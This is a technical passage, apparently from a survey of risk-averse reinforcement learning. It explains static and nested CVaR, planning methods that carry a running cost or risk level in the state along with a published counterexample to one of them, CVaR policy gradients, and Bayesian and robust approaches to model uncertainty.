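Nested CVaR works best against a small error that repeats at every step. For the slipping robot, static CVaR needed an α of about 0.006 to cover 200 steps with a slip probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Nested CVaR covers the same error with α = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, for a run of any length, and its value after 200 steps is exactly the true expected cost of 120. The match is exact because, when the set is rectangular, the adversary can't raise the cost further by remembering earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single fixed transition model achieves the worst case.

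Static CVaR is much less conservative than nested CVaR when a long run contains one large error. If one of the ten steps is certain to be costly and the others are as modelled, the true expected cost is 1.9. Both versions need an α of 0.1 to cover a tenfold error at that step, which gives a static bound of 2.85 and a nested bound of 10. Limiting the number of deviations to one gives exactly 1.9. That limit would be a poor choice for the slipping robot, whose small error counts as a deviation at all 200 steps.

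The choice also depends on whether the planner can keep to its plan. Static CVaR suits a single mission with a fixed end, run by a system that can update its risk level as it goes. If the system plans afresh at every step with the same α, or hands over to another decision-maker who does, it may follow a policy whose static CVaR nobody has calculated. Nested CVaR is then at an advantage because its bound applies to the policy the system will follow.

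## Computing a policy with low tail risk

With static CVaR, unlike nested CVaR, the best action can depend on the cost so far in the run. Suppose the driver from the two-road example makes one trip on each of two days, with independent accidents and no discounting, and wants the lowest CVaR of the total cost at α = 0.75. Every plan that fixes both roads in advance has a CVaR of 32. The driver can lower this to 31.9 by taking the short road on the first day, then taking it again on the second day if there was an accident and taking the long road if there wasn't.

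After an accident, the driver should go back to the short road. The total cost is by then certain to be among the worst three quarters of outcomes, so any further cost counts in full. The driver should therefore minimise the expected cost of the second trip, which is 14.5 on the short road and 16 on the long one. The driver starts from the same place on both mornings, so a policy that depends only on the place and the day cannot include this exception.

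### Adding the running cost to the state

Bäuerle and Ott solved this problem in 2011, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR). Their method builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, which is itself a minimum over a threshold w:

min over policies of CVaR_α(C) = min over w of { w + (1/α) · min over policies of E[(C − w)⁺] }

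The order of two minimisations never matters, so the planner can fix w and look for the policy with the lowest expected excess over it. This is almost an ordinary MDP. The planner only has to add one number to the state: the allowance, or the part of the threshold that the run has not yet used up. If the allowance is w and the next step costs c, the new allowance is (w − c)/γ. Dividing by γ converts it into the units of the next step. Let U(s, w) be the lowest expected excess from state s with allowance w. Then

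U(s, w) = min over actions a of γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′, (w − cost(s, a))/γ)

In a run of fixed length, the planner works backwards from the end, where the excess is −w if the allowance w is negative and zero otherwise. Bäuerle and Ott showed that a policy based only on the state and the allowance can do as well as any policy that uses the whole history, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

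For the two-day driver, a threshold of 26 leaves an allowance of 16 after a safe trip on the short road, which is just enough for the long road. After an accident the allowance is −74, so whatever the driver does next adds to the excess. The table gives the best plan for this threshold and two others.

| Threshold w | Best plan for this threshold | Expected excess | w + excess/0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
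| 20 | Short road on both days | 9 | 32 |
| 26 | Short road, then long road (short road after an accident) | 4.425 | 31.9 |
| 32 | Long road on both days | 0 | 32 |

The planner has to search the whole range of thresholds. Between the thresholds in the table, the last column rises to about 33.2 at w = 22 and 32.8 at w = 27, so a search that started at w = 20 or w = 32 and only moved downhill would miss the best plan.

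The risk level α appears only in this final search, so once the planner has U for every state and allowance, the same table gives the best policy for any α. But the allowance is continuous, and for years many researchers considered the method too inefficient to use in practice.

### Adding the risk level to the state

Chow and colleagues instead added the running risk level y (the inverse of the adversary's remaining budget), which starts at α and always lies between 0 and 1. They took their starting point from Pflug and Pichler, who had shown how to calculate the CVaR of a fixed policy one step at a time. At each step the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′), and the risk level in that state becomes y·ξ(s′). Chow and colleagues then let the planner choose the best action at every step:

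V(s, y) = min over a of { cost(s, a) + γ · max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) }

The factors must lie between 0 and 1/y and average 1 under the nominal model. Chow and colleagues claimed that the solution V(s, y) is the lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve from state s at level y. If so, a single calculation would yield the best policy for every starting state and every α.

Because y is continuous, they calculated V at a limited number of levels and interpolated linearly between them. They interpolated y·V(s, y) rather than V because y·CVaR_y is piecewise linear in y when there are finitely many outcomes. For the short road, y·CVaR_y is 100y up to y = 0.05 and 10y + 4.5 after that, so interpolating between its values at 0, 0.05 and 1 reproduces the curve exactly. Interpolating CVaR_y linearly between 0.05 and 1 would give 59.5 at y = 0.5, where the correct value is 19.

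The curve y·V is also concave, which makes the adversary's problem at each step easy to solve by linear programming. For levels spaced so that each is r times the one below, the claimed error is at most a constant times

(γ/(1 − γ)) · ((r − 1) + ε)

where ε limits how much V may change between level zero and the lowest level above it. The error should therefore vanish as the levels get closer together. For the grid experiment, Chow and colleagues used 21 levels for each of 3,312 states, and the calculation took about two hours.

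A straight line between two points on a concave curve lies below the curve, so interpolation can underestimate the risk but never overestimate it. An estimate of cost with this bias is the opposite of cautious, although Chow and colleagues call it conservative.

### The 2023 counterexample

Hau and colleagues proved that the recursion can give the wrong answer no matter how closely the planner spaces the levels. Their example uses rewards, so here CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and higher is better. A run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In s₂ the reward is always 10. In s₁ the planner can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The run then ends.

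With α = 0.5, it is easy to calculate the CVaR of both policies directly. If the planner plays safe in s₁, the worst half of outcomes consists of all the runs that start there, so the CVaR is 0. If the planner gambles, the worst half contains every loss of 50 (probability 0.2) and some of the rewards of 10 (probability 0.3), so the CVaR is

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14

The best policy is therefore to play safe, and its CVaR is 0.

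In the recursion, the adversary first chooses a probability q for s₁. With a budget of 2, q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the risk level in s₁ then equals q. The gamble's CVaR at level q is −50 if q is at most 0.4 and 100 − 60/q otherwise. The planner compares this with the safe reward of 0 and takes the better action. The table gives the value of the whole run, including the reward of 10 in s₂.

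| Adversary's probability for s₁ | Value if the planner gambles | Value if the planner plays safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The lowest value in the last column is 4, which is also the minimum over all q, so the recursion gives 4, but no policy achieves this value. The recursion lets the planner choose a different action for each q, whereas a real planner has to decide what to do in s₁ before the adversary chooses q. If the planner gambles, the adversary chooses q = 0.4 and the value is −14, and if the planner plays safe, the adversary chooses q = 1 and the value is 0.

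Chow and colleagues' proof contains the same exchange. It moves the choice of later actions outside the adversary's optimisation, as though the order made no difference. For rewards, the largest minimum is never above the smallest maximum, but it can be below it, as 0 is below 4 here.

The running-cost method gives the correct value for this example, 0. For rewards, it maximises w − 2·E[(w − R)⁺], where R is the reward and the factor 2 is 1/α. When the threshold w is between 0 and 10, playing safe in s₁ gives the smallest expected shortfall, w/2, so the expression equals w − w = 0. Every other threshold gives a negative value, such as −50 at w = −50 and −30 at w = 50. The planner maximises over both the policy and the threshold, so the order of the two maximisations doesn't matter.

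Hau and colleagues name six later papers that the error affects, including one on motion planning for automated cars. They also thank Chow for the comments that inspired their paper.

### What still holds

The decomposition by Pflug and Pichler is correct for a fixed policy that ignores the running risk level, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. The guarantee against model errors still holds. The results of the grid experiment remain valid because Chow and colleagues counted how often the vehicle crashed in simulation, but they can't claim that their cautious policy had the lowest possible CVaR.

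The number the recursion produces is no longer valid. The 4 in the example is not a worst-case average reward, because the safe policy would earn 0 if every run started in s₁, which the budget of 2 allows. For costs, the recursion errs in the same direction as the interpolation, so both can make a policy look safer than it is. A planner should therefore simulate the finished policy many times in the nominal model and average the worst fraction α of total costs. This average estimates the policy's real CVaR, on which the guarantee depends.

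Recursions over risk levels are less reliable for EVaR. Ni and Lai proposed one in 2022, but Hau and colleagues show that it can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.75, the recursion gives 1/3, whereas the true EVaR is about 0.14. A planner can avoid recursing over risk levels because EVaR is the minimum over θ of entropic risk plus log(1/α)/θ. For each θ, the planner can find the policy with the lowest entropic risk by working backwards, and then choose the θ that gives the lowest total. As before, both steps are minimisations, so their order can be exchanged.

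### Why the risk level isn't enough

Godbout and Durand used another of Hau and colleagues' examples to look for the cause of the failure. A run again starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, and α is 0.5. In s₂ the reward is 200. In s₁ the planner can take a guaranteed 0, a moderate gamble that loses 100 or wins 400 with equal probability, or a third action that is best only when α is high.

The moderate gamble is the best choice, with a CVaR of 50. Chow and colleagues' algorithm returns a policy that takes the certain 0 when the risk level in s₁ is at most 0.5 and the third action when it is higher. The risk level in an actual run is 0.5, so the planner takes the certain 0. The worst half of outcomes are then all zeros, so the true CVaR is 0, but the recursion gives the policy a value of 100.

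The adversary could bring the average down to 0 only by making s₁ certain. In the recursion, this raises the risk level at s₁ to 1, where the policy switches to the third action instead of taking the guaranteed 0. In a real run, however, the planner would take the guaranteed 0 even if s₁ were certain, because it updates the risk level using factors calculated in advance, not the true probabilities.

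Godbout and Durand state exactly when the recursion gives a policy's correct CVaR. Some worst case over complete paths must split into steps whose risk levels lead the policy to take the actions it actually takes. This is always possible if the policy ignores the risk level. If the policy depends on the risk level, the recursion may overstate the reward, but never understates it. The recursion assigns the true CVaR of 50 to a policy that takes the moderate gamble at risk levels of 0.5 and above and the certain 0 below 0.5, but an algorithm that looks for the highest value will prefer the policy wrongly valued at 100.

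They also prove that no repair can produce a single policy, based on the state and the risk level, that is best for every starting α. In their example, the certain 0 is best for a starting α of 0.25, the moderate gamble for 0.5 and the third action for 0.75. The risk level on reaching s₁ is 0.5 in all three cases, so a single policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level.

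The running-cost method distinguishes these cases. At α = 0.25 the best threshold is 0, and the certain 0 never falls short of it. At α = 0.5 the best threshold is 200, and the moderate gamble has an average shortfall in s₁ of 150, compared with 200 for the certain 0. The method's full table of values covers every α. Godbout and Durand describe the method as limited to one starting α at a time, but this is true only of a single starting threshold.

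### Charging for the excess as it arises

Muni and colleagues identify two practical weaknesses in the original running-cost method. First, the recursion for U has no cost for individual steps, because the excess counts only at the end of the run. A system that learns from experience therefore gets no feedback until then, and gets none at all if the run has no fixed end. Second, the recursion has a useless solution, U = 0 everywhere, and value iteration that starts from zero stays there. Value iteration converges to the correct solution only if the starting guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions.

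Their remedy is to charge each step for the amount by which it increases the excess. In terms of costs, they replace U(s, w) with Ū(s, w) = U(s, w) − (−w)⁺, which leaves out any excess that has already built up. The new equation is

Ū(s, w) = min over a of { (c − w)⁺ − (−w)⁺ + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Ū(s′, (w − c)/γ) }

where c is cost(s, a). Suppose the two-day driver has a threshold of 26 and pays 100 on the first day and 10 on the second. The original method charges 84 at the end. The new one charges 74 after the first trip and 10 after the second, which adds up to the same amount. The best policy doesn't change.

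With the charges, Ū stays within ±c_max/(1 − γ) if every step's cost is within ±c_max. Value iteration then converges to the only bounded solution from any bounded starting guess, shrinking the error by a factor of γ in each round. Allowances beyond ±c_max/(1 − γ) make no difference to Ū, so the planner can ignore them. Godbout and Durand still find tracking the risk level attractive because it stays between 0 and 1, but being able to limit the range of allowances weakens that argument.

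The planner can then divide the remaining range into a grid with spacing Δ and always round the allowance down to a grid point. If costs are never negative, this gives

lowest possible CVaR ≤ CVaR of the computed policy ≤ computed value ≤ lowest possible CVaR + γΔ/((1 − γ)α)

(Adding a constant to every cost removes negative costs without changing the best policy.) The computed value is therefore never too low. By the guarantee for fixed policies, it is also an upper limit on the policy's expected cost under any model errors within the budget of 1/α. Rounding up instead gives a lower limit on the best possible CVaR, so the two calculations together show how much the grid affects the result.

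The bound can require a fine grid. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires about 7,600 allowances for every state at α = 0.1 and about 76,000 at α = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and in Muni and colleagues' tests the upper and lower values converged as the grid became finer.

### Learning from simulated runs

Large problems have too many states for a table, so researchers often represent the policy with a neural network and improve it gradually by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator then serves as the nominal model. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor described the standard way to do this for CVaR in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015), and it is known as a CVaR policy gradient. The policy chooses actions at random with probabilities π(a | s), which depend on adjustable parameters. Each round of training has four steps:

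1. Simulate N runs with the current policy and record their total costs C₁, …, C_N.
2. Estimate VaR as the cost ŵ that a fraction α of the runs exceed.
3. Estimate the gradient of CVaR with respect to the parameters as (1/(αN)) · Σᵢ (Cᵢ − ŵ)⁺ · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where the inner sum covers the steps of run i.
4. Move the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

The third step follows from the same formula for CVaR as before. At the minimum over w, a slight change in w makes no difference, so the gradient depends only on the expected excess. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Moving the opposite way makes the actions in bad runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's cost exceeded VaR. The gradient contains no transition probabilities because the policy's parameters don't affect them.

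Most of the data has no effect on the update. At α = 0.05, at most 5 of every 100 simulated runs contribute to the gradient, and at α = 0.01 only one does. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, show what a better choice of runs could achieve. If the simulator could produce only runs from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by a factor of at least 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. (This ignores the error in estimating VaR.)

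### Blindness to success

Discarding good runs can also stop learning altogether. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze that has a short path through a guarded zone and a longer path around it. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to 32 in total. A guard is present with probability 0.2 and takes a random amount averaging 32 points.

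The expected payment on the short path is only 6.4 points, so the short path has the best average. But in the worst 5% of trips the payment averages about 76 points, far more than the agent could lose by taking the extra steps on the long path, so the long path is the better choice at α = 0.05. The standard CVaR policy gradient never finds the long path because successful runs along it don't enter the calculation. In a typical batch, the worst 5% of runs have either met a guard or failed to reach the target.

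Training stops when too many runs share the same worst result. At one point in the maze experiment, as many as 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target, and all of them had the same low score. VaR then equals that score, so every excess is zero and the gradient is too. This is partly because CVaR itself ignores improvements outside the tail, such as a drop in failures from 90% of runs to 80%.

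Greenberg and colleagues also prove how unlikely the method is to escape by chance. If a fraction β of runs, larger than α, share the worst result, the probability of escaping within n rounds of training is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 runs per round, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this is below one in ten million even for a million rounds.

Their solution, CeSoR, combines two changes. Training starts at a risk level of 1, where every run counts, and gradually moves down to the target α, so successful runs can shape the policy early on. Meanwhile, a separate sampler learns which conditions lead to bad runs and produces those conditions more often. In the maze, it can change how often a guard appears and how much the guard charges. The algorithm corrects for this oversampling by weighting the runs, so if the sampler makes a condition twice as likely, each run with that condition counts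 half as much.

Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR on the maze, a driving task and a task in which the system rents servers to handle user requests. CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR policy gradient in all three and achieved better results on average and in the tail. In the maze, it found the long path. In the driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car in front, whereas a risk-neutral policy had an accident and the standard CVaR policy left too large a gap. The method worked at risk levels as low as 0.01.

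The sampler adds no protection against model errors beyond what CVaR under the original simulator provides. It oversamples conditions in which the current policy does badly, much as the adversary implicit in CVaR does, but the weights cancel this change, so the system still minimises CVaR under the original simulator. The sampler can also change only the conditions that the designers let it control.

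Muni and colleagues describe later work on other limits of these methods. Most CVaR policy gradients consider only policies that depend on the current state, which would leave the two-day driver at 32 instead of 31.9. Including the allowance in the state removes this restriction. Another approach, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the whole distribution of future costs instead of just the average. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that several risk-averse versions of it minimise neither static nor nested risk. In 2025, Ávila Pires and colleagues combined it with an enlarged state, which let them handle a broad class of static risk measures. In 2026, Kim and Min proposed a recursion that estimates the probability of the tail and its value separately, but it works only for runs of fixed length.

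Muni and colleagues' own method also has a version that learns from samples, and it makes much better use of each run. A step's cost determines how every allowance changes, so one observed transition can update the estimates for all allowances on the grid, including those for which the run was a success. Muni and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the correct values for the grid if the system tries every action in every state infinitely often and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.

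Muni and colleagues tested the learning method on a small map with craters, using 5,000 allowances and ten repetitions. At low α, the learned policies had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. They mostly matched the policies calculated from the known model, except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches to a longer and safer one. All these tests used tables, and Muni and colleagues leave a version with neural networks to future work.

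## Risk taken over several candidate models

Every method so far measures risk in one nominal model. But a driver who has seen five accidents in 100 trips has no strong reason to prefer an accident probability of 0.05 to one of 0.04 or 0.06. A Bayesian planner keeps all the candidate models. It starts with a prior, which gives each model a probability before any data arrive, and uses the data to update the prior to a posterior. A substitute that needs less computation is an ensemble, a handful of models fitted separately to the same data. The planner can then apply a risk measure to the variation across models as well as to the randomness within each one.

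### Three places to measure risk

Suppose the short road's accident probability is either 0.01 or 0.09, and the driver considers both equally likely. The road's expected cost is 10.9 in one case and 18.1 in the other. The average accident probability is 0.05, so the overall average cost is still 14.5. A driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.5 can apply it in three ways:

- Tail risk of outcomes in one model. The driver plans with the average accident probability of 0.05 and takes the mean of the worst half of trips, which is 19.
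- Tail risk of expected cost across models. The driver calculates the expected cost in each model and takes the mean over the worst half of the models, which is 18.1.
- Mixed tail risk. The driver imagines drawing a model at random and then a trip from that model, and takes the mean of the worst half of all such trips. This is again 19.

For a single trip, mixed tail risk equals tail risk in the averaged model, because an accident has an overall probability of 0.05 in both. The two differ over many trips, because the same unknown accident probability applies to every trip. The table gives the CVaR of the average cost per trip at α = 0.5.

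| Number of trips | Accident probability known to be 0.05 | Accident probability equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| No limit | 14.5 | 18.1 |

Luck averages out over many trips, but an error in the accident probability does not. If 0.05 is known to be right, the short road becomes the better choice soon after 100 trips, when its tail value drops below the long road's 16. If the probability may be 0.09, the short road never becomes the better choice. Rigter says more generally that judging each model by its expected cost suits a policy that will run many times. For a single journey or course of treatment, chance matters too.

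If a candidate model has probability w, CVaR across the models at any α up to w is at least as high as the expected loss in that model. This is because an adversary who can multiply each model's probability by up to 1/α could give that model all the weight. In the example, α = 0.5 gives this guarantee for both candidates. The guarantee holds for a model missing from the list only if that model's expected loss happens to be below the CVaR.

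### Bounds that hold for most models

Delage and Mannor applied value-at-risk across models in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). In terms of costs, their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the lowest bound y such that

P(expected cost of the policy in the true model > y) ≤ ε

where the probability comes from the posterior. With ε = 0.05, the planner can say that the policy's true expected cost is at most y with 95% probability. This is easier to interpret than a CVaR, as long as the planner believes the posterior.

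Like any VaR, the bound does not depend on how bad the remaining models are. Suppose the driver gives a probability of 0.48 to each of the two accident rates and 0.04 to a third possibility, that half of all trips end in an accident, which would make the expected cost 55. The percentile bound at ε = 0.05 is still 18.1, whereas the CVaR across models at α = 0.05 is 47.6.

Finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how Delage and Mannor optimised an approximation instead. The resulting policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√(εN\*), where N\* measures the amount of data. A smaller ε, which makes the criterion stricter, therefore requires more data for the same accuracy. The approximation can have several local optima, but global search methods gave useful policies in practice.

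*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead bounds the percentile using a set of models. If the set contains the true model with probability 1 − ε, a policy's worst expected loss over the set is a valid percentile bound. If the set is also rectangular, a planner can minimise this worst case by standard robust dynamic programming. However, the set may be much larger than the percentile bound requires.

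*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an action leads to one of two good outcomes, each with a reward of 0.25, or to a bad outcome with a reward of −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for unknown probabilities, with parameters 10, 10 and 1. For ε = 0.2, a standard procedure produces a set of models in which the probabilities may differ from their averages by 0.277 in total. In the worst model in this set, the bad outcome has a probability of 0.18 and the expected reward is 0.025.

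The exact percentile is far less pessimistic. Under this posterior, the expected reward is at least 0.153 with 80% probability, and its average is 0.19. The posterior probability that the bad outcome's probability exceeds 0.18 is about 2%, so the planner's confidence level is about 98% instead of the requested 80%. The set is too large because it also covers uncertainty about which of the two good outcomes is more likely, even though this uncertainty doesn't affect the reward.

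### Worst-case beliefs about the model

A posterior requires a prior, which the planner may not trust. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) requires the planner to specify only nested sets of parameters and a minimum probability that the true parameters lie in each. A policy's score is its expected cost under the worst distribution over parameters that satisfies these bounds.

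For example, suppose the driver is at least 80% sure that the accident probability is between 0.03 and 0.06, and certain that it is between 0.01 and 0.12. The worst distribution consistent with these beliefs puts 80% on 0.06 and 20% on 0.12. The average accident probability is then 0.072, and the short road's expected cost is 16.48, slightly more than the long road's. A robust planner who used only the wider range would calculate a cost of 20.8 for the short road, and one who trusted the narrower range completely would calculate 15.4.

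*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places this approach between the Bayesian and the robust one, because the planner uses prior information without a full prior. Later work relaxed the form of the confidence sets. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) allows sets that don't overlap, so a planner can specify that a value is probably near 0.01 or near 0.09, but not in between. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) also allows information about averages, spreads and the statistical distance from a reference distribution, and shows that the problem stays tractable under mild conditions.

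CVaR across models is a special case of the same idea. By the dual representation, it is the expected loss under the worst of the distributions over models that give no model more than 1/α times its posterior probability. Xu and Mannor's planner states such limits on probability as beliefs, while a planner who uses CVaR derives them from a posterior and a choice of α.

### Training on the worst simulations

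These methods suit problems with a modest number of states. For robots, researchers usually train a neural network in a physics simulator, where the candidate models are different settings of the simulator. In Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulator settings at random and run the current policy once in each.
2. Keep only the worst fraction ε of the runs.
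3. Improve the policy on those runs with a policy gradient method.

The paper defines its objective as the average return in the worst fraction ε of models, which is tail risk across models. But step 2 ranks single runs, which can be among the worst because of their model or because of bad luck, so the algorithm reduces mixed tail risk instead. The difference was probably small in these experiments, since the cautious policy's 10th-percentile return in a given model was close to its average return there. EPOpt starts with ε = 1 and lowers it during training, as CeSoR did later.

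The main test used a simulated one-legged robot that hops forward. The researchers varied its torso mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of its joints. Torso mass averaged 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. They then tested each policy on a grid of settings. The table gives returns, so higher is better, and a return above about 2,500 means the robot kept moving without falling.

| Training runs used | Mean | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
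|---|---|---|---|
| One model with typical settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| All runs from many models (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst 10% of runs (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst 5% of runs (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on many models, without a risk measure, produced most of the improvement in the mean. Training on only the worst 10% of runs then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5%. Narrowing this to the worst 5% made both figures worse, perhaps because it left only 12 of the 240 runs to learn from.

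### When the planner can learn during the run

Mixed tail risk has an advantage over tail risk in a single model when the same error repeats at every step. Take the robot that slips with probability 0.6 instead of the modelled 0.5. Over 200 steps, the path condition called for an α of about 10⁻¹⁶. Now suppose the planner gives a 10% probability to the 0.6 model and 90% to the 0.5 model. Write P̄ for the resulting mixture. Every path then satisfies

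P̄(path) ≥ 0.1 × P₀.₆(path)

so no path is more than ten times as likely under the 0.6 model as under the mixture. The guarantee therefore covers this error at α = 0.1, whether the run has 10 steps or 10,000. The repeated error uses up the budget only once, because the mixture treats it as one mistake about the model and not as 200 separate surprises.

This protection requires more computation. The steps of a run are no longer independent, because early slips make the 0.6 model more likely. A planner that can observe the slips should update its beliefs, and perhaps change its actions, during the run. The standard way to handle this is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which adds the history so far to the state so that every state has an up-to-date posterior.

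Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, minimise static CVaR in this setting. They extend Chow and colleagues' budget to include changes to the prior. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of each model by a factor and the transition probabilities within it by further factors, subject to

(factor for the model) × (factor for step 1) × … × (factor for step H) ≤ 1/α

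along every path of H steps. On the short road with α = 0.5, an adversary facing a single trip does best to double the accident probability in both models, from 0.01 to 0.02 and from 0.09 to 0.18. This gives the mixed tail value of 19. Over many trips, it is better to spend the whole budget on doubling the prior probability of the 0.09 model, which makes that model certain and gives 18.1 per trip. (As in Chow and colleagues' version, exact equality with CVaR requires an adversary with memory.)

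The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so Rigter and colleagues search only the promising ones, running 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one. They treat the problem as a game between the planner and the adversary. This game is based on the recursion that Hau and colleagues later refuted, so even a perfect search might not find the best policy. Their results are still informative because they tested each policy in 2,000 simulated runs.

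One test was a betting game in which a player starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds without knowing the probability of winning. The other was a driving task in which a car crosses a road network without knowing how long each of four types of road tends to take. The table gives the CVaR of the reward, so higher is better. The "averaged model" policy also minimises risk, but in a single model with average transition probabilities. The risk-neutral policy uses the full posterior.

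| Task and risk level | Risk-averse, full posterior | Risk-averse, averaged model | Risk-neutral, full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Betting, α = 0.2 | 20.09 | 19.33 | 17.07 |
| Driving, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 20.65 | 5.56 |
| Driving, α = 0.2 | 27.76 | 20.42 | 21.46 |

The first row shows that averaging the models can badly underestimate risk. The average probability of winning a round is 10/11, so the averaged model puts the probability of six losses in a row at about one in 1.8 million. But under the prior, most of the probability lies close to 0 or 1, so a player who loses once will probably lose again. The true probability of six losses is about 1.9%, which is inside the 3% tail. The policy that used the full posterior hardly bet and kept its 10 units, while the policy that used the averaged model lost everything in the worst 3% of games.

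In the second row, the standard errors are about 1, so the gap between the two risk-averse policies could be due to chance. The gaps in the driving task are clearer, although a CVaR policy gradient did slightly better there at α = 0.03, with 23.92. In all these tests, the researchers drew the true model from the same prior that the planner used, so the results cover only the case where the prior is correct.

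### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning methods commonly penalise uncertain actions to keep a policy out of areas without data, separately from any aversion to risk. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) proposes that risk aversion can serve both purposes. Its method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks on the dataset. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere.

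To simulate a step, 1R2R draws several possible next states from the ensemble, estimates the value of each, and continues from one of the worst. This applies nested risk to the mixture of models. An action can score badly because its results are random or because the models disagree about them.

A special case shows how the two combine. Suppose each network predicts a normally distributed next state with standard deviation σ_A, and the networks' averages differ from one another with standard deviation σ_E. If the value changes by K for each unit of change in the state, the risk penalty at α = 0.1 is

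1.755 × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

With K = 1 and no randomness, a disagreement of σ_E = 1 between the models adds 1.755 to the penalty. If randomness already gives σ_A = 3, the same disagreement adds only 0.28. Doubt about the model therefore adds little to the penalty where outcomes are noisy. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that controlling each source of uncertainty separately might be important, especially if the method estimates one of them badly.

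They tested 1R2R against the leading offline methods of the time. In a currency task, the system had to exchange 100 units before a deadline at a fluctuating rate. In a simulated HIV treatment task, it chose doses of two drugs whose effects varied at random. The table shows the rewards for each method, including two versions of 1R2R that each leave out one component.

| Method | Currency, CVaR at α = 0.1 | Currency, average | HIV, CVaR at α = 0.1 | HIV, average |
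|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| One network instead of an ensemble | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Ensemble without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |

In the currency task, almost all the benefit came from caution about the exchange rate, and the ensemble added little. In the HIV task, both components seem to help, and even to improve the average result. But the scores without them varied widely between training runs, and RAMBO, a robust method that ignores outcome risk, did nearly as well as 1R2R, with a CVaR of 52.5.

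The evidence that risk aversion keeps a policy close to its data comes mainly from robot benchmarks with no randomness, where disagreement between the networks is the main thing to avoid. Without risk aversion, training became unstable on several datasets, and the average score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 92.9 to 55.3. But 1R2R did much worse on some datasets that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. With strong random forces on a walking robot, its CVaR was 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a simple risk-neutral method.

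In these comparisons, the researchers tuned every method's settings, including the α that sets 1R2R's level of risk aversion, by running policies in the true environment. Someone with only a fixed dataset would have to choose α without that feedback.

### Separate caution for chance and for model error

Applying one risk measure inside another gives separate control over the two sources of uncertainty. In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) use an inner measure for outcomes within each model and an outer measure across the posterior over models. They compare this with mixed CVaR using the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. Mixed CVaR at α = 0.05 pools all the possible distributions and averages the income of the poorest 5% of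 the pool. The layered version calculates the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then averages those results over the worst half of the distributions.

For the short road, let both levels be 0.5. The inner CVaR is 11.8 if the accident probability is 0.01 and 26.2 if it is 0.09, so the layered risk is 26.2. Mixed CVaR at α = 0.5 is only 19, but layering is not always more cautious. The layered adversary can make a model up to twice as likely, and an outcome within that model up to twice as likely, so it can make a combination of the two up to four times as likely. Mixed CVaR at the matching level of α = 0.25 is 28, which is above the layered risk. In general, layered CVaR with levels α₁ and α₂ is never above mixed CVaR at α₁ × α₂.

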